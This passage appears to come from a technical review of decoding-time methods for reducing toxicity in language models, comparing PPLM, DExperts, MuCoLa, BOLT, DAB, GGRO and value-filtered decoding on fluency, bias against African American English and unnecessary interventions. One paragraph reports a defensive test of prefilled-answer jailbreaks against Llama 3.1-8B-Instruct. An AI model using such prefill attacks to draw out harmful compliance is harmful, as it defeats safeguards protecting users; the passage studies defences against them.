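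PPLM's settings may also have made its results worse than necessary. Liu and colleagues had chosen them using twenty toxicity prompts, and PPLM was too slow for them to repeat the search for sentiment. A smaller step might have prevented most of the collapses, though it would probably have weakened control further.

### Control at the wrong positions

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, argue that much of the lost fluency comes from applying control at every token, including those where the attribute does not belong. In one example, PPLM steers a text about potatoes towards military topics. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely candidates include "vegetables" and "crops", but PPLM's most likely candidate is "war". The potato becomes one of the first "war weapons" in the generated text, which soon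 degenerates into "it was war war for war".

Their method, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that changes the control strength from one position to the next. The simpler version uses a list of words that express the attribute. At each step it adds up the probabilities that the base model gives to the listed words, and calls the total t. The control strength λ then becomes

λ · t / τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. In the potato example, the regulator holds control back after "first", and the text continues with "major crops". Later the text mentions the British, and GPT-2's own candidates include "army" and "navy". Control becomes stronger there, and the program writes "navy".

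For detoxification, the list contains toxic words and τ is 0.05 for both PPLM and DExperts. If the listed words have a total probability of 0.005, control drops to a tenth of its normal strength. At a total of 0.20, the formula makes control four times as strong as normal, although DExperts caps the increase. The program therefore leaves most of the text alone and intervenes when an insult is likely.

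Gu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Medium, running each method at a range of strengths on two prompts that often lead to abusive text, one of which ends with "called me". The first three columns of figures are averages over those strengths, and toxicity is the mean Perspective score. The next column comes from a straight line fitted to perplexity against toxicity. The last column gives human ratings from 1 to 5 at each method's best strength.

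| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Perplexity added per 0.1 cut in toxicity | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 19.6 | 0.24 | – | – |
| PPLM | 0.50 | 30.6 | 0.31 | 10.0 | 2.88 |
| PPLM with regulator | 0.44 | 21.9 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 3.08 |
| DExperts | 0.41 | 24.4 | 0.25 | 4.3 | 3.44 |
| DExperts with regulator | 0.39 | 20.2 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 3.63 |

The regulator removed about nine tenths of the fluency loss from both methods and slightly lowered average toxicity. Human readers saw a smaller improvement in fluency, about 0.2 points. At the best strengths, the regulator reduced the toxicity they found in PPLM's text from 34% to 23%, while DExperts' text stayed at about 20%.

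Two prompts are a very small sample, and both suit the regulator. After "called me", the danger is an insult in the next few words, which a word list can detect. After "he grabbed", the listed words might have almost no probability, so the regulator would weaken control just when the sentence was about to turn violent. In the military test, the regulator also sometimes made errors on words with several meanings, such as "tank" and "company".

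It is also unclear how much the choice of positions matters. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed vector to hidden states at randomly chosen positions. On Llama 3.1-8B, steering about half the positions kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. On Gemma 2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of positions steered. Part of CAT-PAW's benefit might therefore come from intervening less often. A regulator that switched control on and off at random would show how much, but Gu and colleagues did not test one.

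### How single measures mislead

Perplexity favours repetitive text, which makes it misleading in Mahesh's results. Ctrl-G's sentences used 13 word pairs and had a perplexity of 29.5, while the fine-tuned model's sentences were far more varied but had a perplexity of 67.8. The scores came from GPT-2 Large, which had also written Ctrl-G's sentences and so probably gave them a lower perplexity.

Mean perplexity can be the same whether a method damages every text slightly or ruins a few. A method that raised every text's perplexity from 30 to 142 would have the same mean as the example with one ruined text in 100. The median would be 142 in the first case and 30 in the second. But the median alone would not reveal the ruined text, so a study should also report how many texts exceed some very high perplexity.

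Distinct-n has the opposite weakness to perplexity. It can be high for nonsense, because a random string of words almost never repeats itself. In the sentiment test, PPLM had a higher distinct-2 than uncontrolled GPT-2 despite its extreme perplexity. In the CAT-PAW test, its distinct-1 rose from 0.24 to 0.31 as its perplexity got worse. Some of that extra variety could be genuine, but distinct-n doesn't measure whether the text makes sense.

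Text length also affects distinct-n. A 20-word text contains 18 three-word sequences, so its distinct-3 cannot exceed 0.90. An 8-word text contains only six, which limits its distinct-3 to 0.75. When Liu and colleagues ran DExperts without its expert to make text more positive, distinct-1 rose from 0.58 to 0.65 and distinct-3 fell from 0.84 to 0.78. Shorter continuations would produce both changes even if the text were no more repetitive.

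### Comparing methods at equal suppression

Fluency scores are also a poor way to compare methods when one controls the text much more than another. In a sentiment test by Zhong and colleagues, PPLM had a perplexity of 35, against 52 for DExperts and 170 for GeDi, and human raters ranked their fluency in the same order. Liu and colleagues had earlier measured a higher perplexity for PPLM than for either of the others. But in Zhong and colleagues' test, only 69% of PPLM's texts had the right sentiment, compared with about 94% for GeDi and 95% for DExperts. PPLM's text may have been more fluent simply because PPLM had changed it less.

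A fairer comparison runs each method at several strengths on the same base model, prompts and sampling settings. It then reads off the perplexity of each at one chosen level of toxicity. The CAT-PAW figures allow a rough version of this. A fitted line passes through the average of the points it was fitted to, so if each line covers the same strengths as the averages, perplexity at a toxicity of 0.50 would be:

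- 30.6 for PPLM and 20.4 for DExperts
- 21.4 for PPLM and 19.7 for DExperts, both with the regulator

At equal toxicity, DExperts leads by about 10 points. This is more than the 6-point gap between the averages because DExperts had also removed more toxicity. With the regulator, its lead shrinks to less than 2 points. So on these two prompts, most of PPLM's extra damage came from how it distributed control over the text, and little was an unavoidable result of changing hidden states. But the lines cover only the smooth part of each curve, so they don't describe collapse at higher strengths.

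Gu and colleagues also compared four methods on sentiment, using 15 neutral prompts and top-10 sampling for each method. Raising the probability of positive text by 0.1 added 12.7 points of perplexity for PPLM, 9.4 for GeDi, 6.8 for DExperts and 5.4 for FUDGE. In topic control, PPLM lost less fluency than FUDGE per extra topic word on all six topics. Counting topic words favours PPLM, which promotes the listed words directly, but the result shows that gradient-based steering does not always reduce fluency more than weighted decoding.

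Comparing methods at the same level of control can also remove most of an apparent difference in fluency. See and colleagues compared two ways of making a chatbot use rarer words, weighted decoding and retraining, and concluded that retraining produced less nonsense. When both methods produced words about as rare as those in human replies, weighted decoding was rated 3.45 for fluency and retraining 3.43. At two other roughly matched levels, weighted decoding scored only 0.07 points lower. Its fluency fell sharply only at a weight of 8, where its words were far rarer than the retrained chatbot's at any setting.

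Researchers can also set a minimum level of fluency and compare how much each method suppresses. *Steerable by Design* (2026) does this for attacks that try to remove a concept from steered text, reporting the most that each attack removes while fluency stays at 80% or more of its original level. A detoxification study could report the largest cut in toxicity that keeps at least 80% of the base model's rated fluency.

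A comparison of methods has to account for unreadable texts, because a toxicity classifier will usually label gibberish as non-toxic. If 95 texts in 100 score as non-toxic and 10 of those are unreadable, the method has produced 85 usable texts. Counting only texts that are both non-toxic and readable would prevent a method from scoring better by producing gibberish.

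## Can gradients be used to choose the token weights?

Yes, because moving a model's last hidden state amounts to adding biases to its logits, so a program can get those biases from a gradient instead of scoring each candidate token. Two hybrid methods, BOLT and discrete auto-regressive biasing, write text token by token, as weighted decoding does, and use the gradient of a toxicity score for the whole draft to set the biases for the next draft. In the papers that introduced them, both methods wrote more fluent text than earlier methods that use gradients to sample a whole text, and they removed at least as much toxicity. Neither paper's tests included DExperts, FUDGE or GeDi.

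### Hidden-state steps as logit biases

In RE-Control's formula, moving the last hidden state by d adds Wd to the logits, where each row of the matrix W is one token's output vector. In the earlier two-number example, one gradient step moved the hidden state by (0.3, 0.4). The output vector of "left" is (0.92, 1), so its bias is 0.92 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.68. The biases of "shouted" and "hit" are −0.08 and −0.40. Exponentiating the three biases gives weights of 1.97, 0.93 and 0.67. Multiplying the base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 by these weights and renormalizing gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the same probabilities that steering produced.

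But most sets of biases match no step. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves that a model's logits can vary in only as many dimensions as its hidden state has, so GPT-2 Large's 50,257 logits can vary in only 1,280 dimensions. Suppose "laughed" had the output vector (0.46, 0), halfway between those of "left" and "hit". Its bias would always be the average of theirs. A word filter could ban "hit" without changing the weight of "laughed", but a step that lowered the logit of "hit" by 10 and didn't change that of "left" would also lower that of "laughed" by 5, which divides its weight by about 150.

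*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that this limit does not restrict which token can rank first, so in theory it does not affect greedy decoding. The limit matters more for sampling, which also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens.

Steering can give tokens weights of the same form as those in DExperts, a weighted decoding method. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that, in a simplified language model, adding a fixed vector with strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(α · M), where M is the token's log-odds between contexts that express a concept and contexts that do not. DExperts uses an expert and an anti-expert in place of the two sets of contexts.

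### Steps in earlier layers

A change to an earlier layer, or to PPLM's stored keys and values, still affects the next token's logits only through the last hidden state. If that state moves from u to u′, the biases are W(u′ − u), which belong to the same restricted set. But the layers in between transform the change, so the same step can produce different biases in different sentences. Altered keys and values also have a lasting effect that biases on a single token's logits cannot reproduce.

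*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares the effects of steering different layers of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with vectors trained to improve reasoning. Steering at most earlier layers produced similar average shifts in the final hidden state, but steering at the last layer produced a qualitatively different shift. Last-layer methods such as RE-Control may therefore favour different words from methods that act earlier, although nobody has checked this for toxicity.

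### Sampling a whole text by gradient

Another family of methods adjusts all the words of a continuation together. It gives each text y an energy, which is low when the text is both fluent and safe:

E(y) = −log p(y) − λ · s(y)

The aim is to sample each text y with a probability proportional to exp(−E(y)) = p(y) · exp(λ · s(y)), where p(y) is the base model's probability, s(y) is a safety score and λ is the control strength. This is the whole-text version of the exponential weights.

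Langevin dynamics samples from such a distribution by taking noisy gradient steps towards lower energy, as SEA does. The noise keeps the program from settling at the nearest low-energy point and returning much the same text every time. With small steps and the right amount of noise, the program in the long run visits each region in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. It never has to add up the probabilities of all possible texts, because that sum is a constant and its gradient is zero.

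However, the method needs y to vary continuously, and words don't: there is no intermediate value between "hit" and "left". The program therefore has to work with continuous stand-ins for words and convert them to words at the end.

### COLD and MuCoLa

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) represents each position by a logit for every token in the vocabulary, or about a million numbers for 20 GPT-2 tokens. The base model receives each position as input in the form of a mixture of word embeddings, as in PPLM's one-token lookahead. The energy's fluency term compares the probabilities at each position with the base model's predictions from the preceding mixtures. COLD starts from a greedy continuation and takes 2,000 steps, while the noise shrinks from 1 to 0.01.

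Taking the top-scoring token at each position can produce disfluent text, because the other terms in the energy compete with fluency. COLD therefore works from left to right and, at each position, picks the token with the highest adjusted logit from the base model's k most likely tokens. This protects fluency but can undo some of the control. If the token that the constraints favor is not among those k, COLD has to pick another, which changes the candidates for the next position. Qin and colleagues tested COLD on story writing and on generating text with required keywords, but not on reducing toxicity.

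*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which represents each position by a single embedding (1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large). MuCoLa starts from random tokens and takes up to 250 noisy gradient steps, replacing every vector with the nearest real word embedding after each step. Without this replacement, most low-energy results were garbled.

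The replacement cancels small steps. If "hit" were at 0 on a line and "shouted" at 1, a step of 0.4 from "hit" would end up back at "hit", while a step of 0.6 would end up at "shouted". MuCoLa therefore increases its step size when the text stops changing.

MuCoLa also sets its control strength automatically. Its energy is

E(y) = −log p(y) + λ · (f(y) − ε)

where f(y) is a classifier's estimate that the text is toxic and ε is the highest acceptable value, 0.01 in the toxicity test. While f(y) exceeds ε, λ grows and pushes harder against toxicity. Once the text passes, λ shrinks towards zero and only the fluency term remains. If repeated attempts fail, MuCoLa returns an ordinary sample from the base model, whether or not it is toxic.

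Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that neither method samples from its intended distribution. COLD spreads probability over all the vectors between words, so a text's chance of being chosen depends on its surroundings as well as its own energy. MuCoLa computes slopes only at real words, and the slopes at separate points don't show which point has lower energy. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) also criticizes MuCoLa's replacement step. Du and colleagues tested both methods on a toy language with two words, where they could calculate the right answer. COLD was far off, while MuCoLa came close at some step sizes but was never exact. The samplers they designed to converge correctly generally wrote more fluent text with better control.

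### MuCoLa against weighted decoding

Kumar and colleagues compared MuCoLa with three weighted decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25 | 0.85 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 0.371 | 13 | 0.78 |
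| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38 | 0.82 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 30 | 0.82 |

MuCoLa seems to match DExperts on toxicity and beat it on fluency, but some of the figures in this comparison are older. The GPT-2 and GeDi rows are identical to those in the 2021 DExperts study, and the DExperts row matches the version that used GPT-2 Small for its two extra models. The version with GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 32, which reduces MuCoLa's lead from 8 points to 2. MuCoLa's text may also have received lower toxicity scores because it was scored with a later version of Perspective.

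Human readers rated MuCoLa and DExperts about equally. Three people judged each pair of continuations. On toxicity, 8.5% of judgements favoured MuCoLa and 9.5% favoured DExperts, and the rest were ties. On fluency, the figures were 22.5% and 23%. MuCoLa was slightly better at staying on the prompt's topic (22.5% against 19%), but it took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation.

FUDGE's strange pair of figures in the TRACE and LTLA comparisons probably comes from a copying error. Both list its expected maximum toxicity as 0.302, which is DExperts' score in this table.

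MuCoLa's threshold, ε, had little effect on fluency. On 100 prompts, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.01 cut toxicity probability from 0.268 to 0.094, while perplexity fell slightly, from 32 to 29, and distinct-1 fell from 0.58 to 0.55. In 50-token sentiment tests, however, many texts ended in repetition, which tends to lower perplexity.

### BOLT

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, attribute the slowness of COLD and MuCoLa to adjusting words without using the way each word depends on the ones before it. BOLT adjusts biases instead and lets the base model write. One round has four steps:

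1. The base model writes a continuation from left to right. At each position the program adds a bias to every logit and takes the top token.
2. A classifier scores the finished continuation for toxicity, and a language model scores its fluency with a weight of 0.1.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the combined score back through the classifier and the base model to the biases.
4. The program updates the biases and starts a new draft.

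Gradients can't pass through the step that picks the top token. BOLT therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which keeps the chosen token when generating text but treats it as the underlying logits when computing the gradient. BOLT also gives the biases less weight later in the text, because earlier changes already affect what follows. In a 20-token continuation, the bias has a weight of 0.75 at position 5 and 0.25 at position 15.

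In the toxicity test, BOLT stopped when the classifier's estimate of toxicity fell below 1%, or after eight rounds. To save memory, it stores 1,280 numbers for each position and multiplies them by the base model's output matrix to get the biases. The biases therefore have the form Wd, so BOLT is both weighted decoding and last-layer steering.

### Discrete auto-regressive biasing

A small change to BOLT's biases often leaves every top token the same. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, ran BOLT for 50 rounds and found that it changed fewer and fewer tokens while its perplexity worsened. Their own method, DAB, uses the gradient to pick whole words:

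1. The base model writes a draft, taking the top token each time.
2. The gradient of the classifier's score estimates, for every position, how much each possible replacement token would improve the draft. The program samples one "bias token" per position, favouring those with high estimates, from the base model's 250 likeliest tokens.
3. The program penalises every token in the vocabulary by the squared distance between its embedding and that of the bias token, after scaling the penalties to match the size of the logits.
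4. The base model writes a new draft with the penalised logits.

The bias tokens need not form a sentence, since they only guide the next draft. Suppose the logits of "hit", "shouted" and "left" are 2, 1.5 and 1, and the bias token is "left". If their squared distances from "left" are 3, 1 and 0, scaling them gives penalties of 2.55, 0.85 and 0. The new logits are −0.55, 0.65 and 1, so the model writes "left". If the penalties are halved, the logits are 0.72, 1.07 and 1, and the model writes "shouted", a compromise between the original "hit" and the suggested "left".

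DAB's penalty is also close to a step in the last hidden state. With e for the bias token's embedding and e_v for that of token v,

−‖e − e_v‖² = −‖e‖² + 2 e · e_v − ‖e_v‖²

The first term is the same for all tokens, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. GPT-2 uses one table for both embeddings and output vectors, so the middle term is the bias from moving the hidden state by 2e. The last term is a fixed penalty for each token, like a vocabulary shift.

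DAB writes each draft about 2.4 times as fast as BOLT because DAB's gradient passes only through the classifier, while BOLT's must also pass through every step of writing. But a finished text took about as long with either method in the toxicity test, because Pynadath and Zhang had DAB write 20 drafts and BOLT at most eight to make the times similar.

### Detoxification results for the hybrids

Liu, Khalifa and Wang tested GPT-2 Large on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. For 100 prompts, people also chose the most fluent of three continuations and labelled each as toxic or not.

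| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Chosen as most fluent | Toxic according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.404 | 0.307 | 6.6 | – | – |
| COLD | 0.340 | 0.239 | 17.1 | 31.5% | 16.9% |
| MuCoLa | 0.309 | 0.142 | 35.1 | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| BOLT | 0.265 | 0.111 | 12.8 | 51.0% | 15.5% |

BOLT cut toxicity probability by 64%, MuCoLa by 54% and COLD by 22%. Human evaluators confirmed BOLT's advantage in fluency but found almost no difference in toxicity. COLD ran for at most 400 steps in this comparison, a fifth of the number in its own paper, which may have weakened its results.

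The speed and diversity measurements cover only sentiment. BOLT produced 13.8 tokens per second, compared with 2.0 for COLD and 0.8 for MuCoLa. BOLT also had the highest distinct-3, at 0.65, compared with 0.30 for COLD and 0.55 for MuCoLa. MuCoLa had better control than BOLT, with 87% of its texts showing the right sentiment according to an outside classifier, compared with 80% for BOLT.

Pynadath and Zhang also used 1,000 prompts and 20-token continuations. They added LM-Steer, a method from *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) that learns a linear change to the output vectors in advance and needs no gradient during generation.

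| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Share toxic | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.266 | 10.2% | 38.9 | 2.4% |
| MuCoLa | 0.269 | 7.6% | 58.0 | 0.6% |
| LM-Steer | 0.265 | 7.9% | 52.7 | 0.6% |
| BOLT | 0.264 | 6.8% | 27.3 | 0.1% |
| DAB | 0.211 | 6.8% | 25.6 | 0.1% |

DAB lowered the worst scores but produced as many toxic texts as BOLT. Pynadath and Zhang describe the share of toxic texts only as the percentage of text predicted to be toxic, so it may not be the same measure as toxicity probability. They also give no result for uncontrolled GPT-2, so the size of each reduction is unknown. Neither toxicity test includes distinct-n. The last column measures repetition only within a text, so it would miss 25 nearly identical continuations of one prompt, which could well happen when a method always takes the top token.

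### Do the hybrids keep the advantages of both parents?

The hybrids keep the most useful feature of each method. The base model chooses each word based on the actual words before it, which helps explain the hybrids' fluency. The classifier scores a whole draft, so it doesn't need FUDGE's training on unfinished text, and the next draft can replace an early word, such as "grabbed", that appears before the sentence turns violent.

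Choosing the token weights with gradients takes several drafts, whereas weighted decoding finishes in one pass, so a user could not start reading until the last draft was done. BOLT's perplexity was still nearly twice that of uncontrolled GPT-2, although a penalty on repeated words may explain part of the increase.

It is also unclear how much the gradient contributes, because BOLT stops at the first draft that passes its classifier and DAB keeps the best of 20. A fair test would let DExperts generate the same number of drafts and keep the one that the same classifier rated safest.

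### Gradient-chosen words in chat answers

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) adapts DAB to chat models. Its method, GGRO, lets the chat model write normally until its next-token probabilities are widely spread, a sign of uncertainty. GGRO then inserts the token that ranks highest by a reward model's gradient, and the chat model continues until it is uncertain again. GGRO tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. It always inserts the top token instead of sampling, because sampling from a large reward model's noisy gradients made the text unstable.

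Lin and Zhang tested Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests for which an attacker had already written the start of a compliant answer. The attack succeeded 54% of the time without control, 43% with ARGS (weighted decoding), 42% with SEA (Langevin sampling on logits) and 34% when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers. SEA had easily beaten ARGS in Yuan and colleagues' test, which used requests without a prewritten opening. Here the two were about equally effective against the attack, but SEA lowered the average helpfulness score from 8.03 to 7.34, while ARGS raised it to 8.12. Lin and Zhang blame SEA's direct changes to the logits, which often made its answers incoherent. They report especially large gains for GGRO under such attacks, but its reward model both supplies the gradients and selects among the finished segments, so part of the gain may come from selection.

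## How much harmless text is suppressed as well?

Both methods suppress harmless text when the attribute model mistakes it for unsafe text. These mistakes are most common with African American English and text that mentions minorities. Both methods can also change answers that would have been safe without them. Value-filtered decoding, a form of weighted decoding, can limit how often this happens, but in its own tests the strictest limit left no measurable gain in safety. None of the gradient-based methods covered so far has a comparable limit.

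### Dialect and mentions of minorities

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), and a filter that generates ten texts and keeps the least toxic. For the first three methods, it measured how well the resulting models predicted existing non-toxic tweets. One set of tweets was in African American English, a second contained equivalents in White-aligned English, and a third contained 1,000 tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

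PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. GeDi and DAPT also disproportionately worsened the model's predictions of minority mentions and African American English. Some of the overall rise in perplexity occurred because the methods learned from online comments but were tested on tweets. That can't easily explain why the rise differed so much between groups of tweets.

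Without control, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's control strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. They ran GeDi's main perplexity test at a strength of only 0.3, because the default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. These figures are so extreme partly because a few words with near-zero probability can dominate perplexity. In a 20-token tweet, dividing the probability of one token by a million doubles the perplexity of the whole tweet.

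Human judgements showed a similar pattern. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect, with those of uncontrolled GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower after prompts in African American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where people preferred GeDi's text half as often as they did after White-aligned prompts.

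Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for these groups are common in toxic comments. An attribute model learns both patterns. If "Muslim" is more likely under DExperts' anti-expert than under its expert, DExperts will suppress the word even in a sentence about a wedding. PPLM would move the hidden states away from the word if its classifier had learned the same association. Retrained models showed the bias too, so it comes more from the data than from how a method uses the data.

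### When most remaining alarms are false

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, DeepMind researchers tested retraining on filtered web text, filtering finished samples, and PPLM, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. At least three people judged each of 300 continuations per setting. After strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among the high-scoring texts from the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

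A classifier with constant error rates would produce this pattern. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 90 of them and 18 harmless texts, so 83% of the texts it flags are toxic. If a control method reduces the number of toxic texts to 5, the classifier flags 4 or 5 of them and about 20 harmless texts, so 18% of the texts it flags are toxic.

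Two recent methods, TRACE and LTLA, reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability to about 0.015. At a score this low, much of what Perspective still flags may be harmless, and lowering the score further could mean suppressing more harmless text.

The DeepMind team also measured how well the retrained models could still predict text by and about different groups. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well. Afterwards, its predictions worsened for both, but more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets. These results come from retraining on filtered data, so they show the harm a biased classifier can cause but don't measure the damage from PPLM or weighted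 decoding.

Perspective's errors also distorted the apparent benefit for each dialect. The team used tweets as prompts and compared Perspective's scores with human ratings, where 0 means nobody found the text toxic and 1 means everybody did.

| Measure | Model | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Original | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Retrained | 0.22 | 0.14 |
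| Average human rating | Original | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating | Retrained | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective, text after prompts in African American English was more toxic both before and after retraining. Human raters found no clear difference.

Predictive loss, the logarithm of perplexity, can also barely change when a filter removes a lot of harmless text. The team proved that if a filter on finished texts accepts at least a share ε of the model's samples, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, loss rises by at most 0.046, and perplexity by less than 5%. A filter could therefore reject nearly every text about actresses and still pass a perplexity test. A large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but bias can also exist when the gap is small.

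### Leaving safe answers alone

A control method can also change text that the attribute model would have judged safe. Einbinder and colleagues count an "unnecessary intervention" whenever the method alters a safe answer that the base model would have written, even if the new answer is also safe. Any change can affect style, helpfulness or accuracy, which the safety score doesn't measure.

Most weighted decoding makes such changes constantly. ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced, gives each of the k likeliest tokens the score

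LM(v) + w · r(v)

where LM(v) is the base model's output for token v, r(v) is the reward for the text with v added, and w is the control strength. The program then takes the highest-scoring token or samples according to the scores. In their own test on dialogue, taking the top token with w = 1.5 raised the average reward by about 20% over ordinary greedy decoding. The reward fell again when w became too large, and answers strayed further from the prompt. The reward model, which also measured the result, picked the answer that people preferred in only 75% of test pairs.

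ARGS and exponential weighting can both reverse the base model's ranking of two harmless words because of a negligible difference in safety. Suppose the words have base probabilities of 0.35 and 0.33, and their chances of leading to a safe answer are 0.95 and 0.99. If ARGS adds these chances to the probabilities with w = 1, the scores are 1.30 and 1.32, so it chooses the second word. Exponential weighting with λ = 5 also makes the second word more likely.

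Value-filtered decoding ignores such differences. It deletes every token whose value V(v) is below a threshold c, then rescales the remaining probabilities. V(v) is the chance that the base model will finish the answer safely. In the earlier example, "hit" has a value of 0.1, so filtering with c = 0.3 deletes it and raises the probabilities of "left" and "shouted" from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375. "Left" is still 1.67 times as likely as "shouted", as it was in the base model.

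### How often can the filter disturb a safe answer?

Let p be the share of the base model's answers to a prompt that are safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for this prompt, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

If 90% of the answers are safe, (1 − p)/p is 0.111. The limit is then 0.429 × 0.111, or 4.8%, at c = 0.3 and 11% at c = 0.5.

The proof tracks the odds that an answer will turn out unsafe. With p = 0.9, these odds start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall to 0.3, they must rise to 7 to 3, which is 21 times as high. Among answers that end safely, the expected odds at the next token equal the current odds, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of ever holding 21 coins. The same limit applies to the odds over the whole answer, so it does not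 grow with the answer's length.

The limit is not very informative for risky prompts. At c = 0.3, it is 43% if half the answers are safe and exceeds 100% if 20% are safe. For a mixture of prompts, the formula averages (1 − p)/p over the safe answers, so a few risky prompts can account for most of the limit. For example, if 95% of safe answers come from prompts with p = 0.99 and the rest from prompts with p = 0.1, the overall limit at c = 0.3 is about 20%.

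The argument does not depend on the hard threshold. The same limit should apply to exponential weighting when λ varies, because λ is zero, and the method does nothing, until the expected value falls below the level c. Exponential weighting with a fixed λ has no such limit, because it reweights tokens at every step.

### Calibrating an imperfect scorer

The proof requires each token's true value, but in practice a classifier estimates it. If the classifier underestimates every value by 0.3, a filter with c = 0.3 will delete a token whose true value is 0.55. The estimated odds then don't behave like a fair game, so the limit no longer holds.

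Einbinder and colleagues fix this with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold c from examples. They collect safe answers that the base model wrote to new prompts and record the lowest estimated value in each. The filter would have disturbed any answer whose lowest value is below c. They then choose the highest c that would have disturbed slightly less than a chosen share α of the answers. With 860 safe answers and α = 0.05, at most 42 may have a lowest value below c. The chance of disturbing a new safe answer is then at most 5%, whatever mistakes the classifier makes. A poor classifier needs a lower threshold, so the filter improves safety less.

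This guarantee holds only if future prompts and answers resemble the calibration set. It also covers only the average across all safe answers. If 10% of safe answers go to speakers of African American English and the filter disturbs 32% of those but only 2% of the others, the average is still 5%. Calibrating separately for each dialect would prevent this, but the program would have to identify the dialect.

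Errors in the safety labels are a further problem. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge, and its labels matched theirs on 91% of 280 sampled answers. Under its instructions, any answer containing an explicit slur is unsafe, even if it quotes the word to condemn it. Blocking such an answer therefore does not count as an unnecessary intervention under the guarantee.

### Tests against exponential weighting and ARGS

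Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with exponential weighting, ARGS and CARDS, a method that accepts or rejects sampled tokens according to their scores. All four methods used the same value classifier, so differences in classifier quality do not affect the results. The researchers tested three models on three datasets, with 500 prompts for each main comparison.

The table shows how the filter's results on HH-RLHF change with α. The last two columns come from a smaller test, in which 84% of the base model's answers were harmless.

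| Limit α | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At α = 0.05 the filter changed 17% of answers but did not make them measurably safer. Only about 4 of those 17 percentage points can be unnecessary interventions, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe answers without making them safe. This can happen at a low threshold, because each token only has to leave a small chance of a safe ending. The safety gain became clear at α = 0.25 and above, where the filter may change a quarter or more of safe answers. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

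At the same level of safety, the filter kept answers closer to the base model's than the other methods did. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar or better on two datasets, but it had no advantage on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF. When the base model's answer was already safe, the other methods made answers less safe and less helpful, while the filter did little damage.

None of the other methods left any answer unchanged, but this comparison probably exaggerates the filter's advantage. The filter keeps the base model's first sampled token if it passes. Exponential weighting draws 40 tokens and then samples again from them, so it could produce a different answer even if the weights had no effect. Comparing two independent answers from the base model would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

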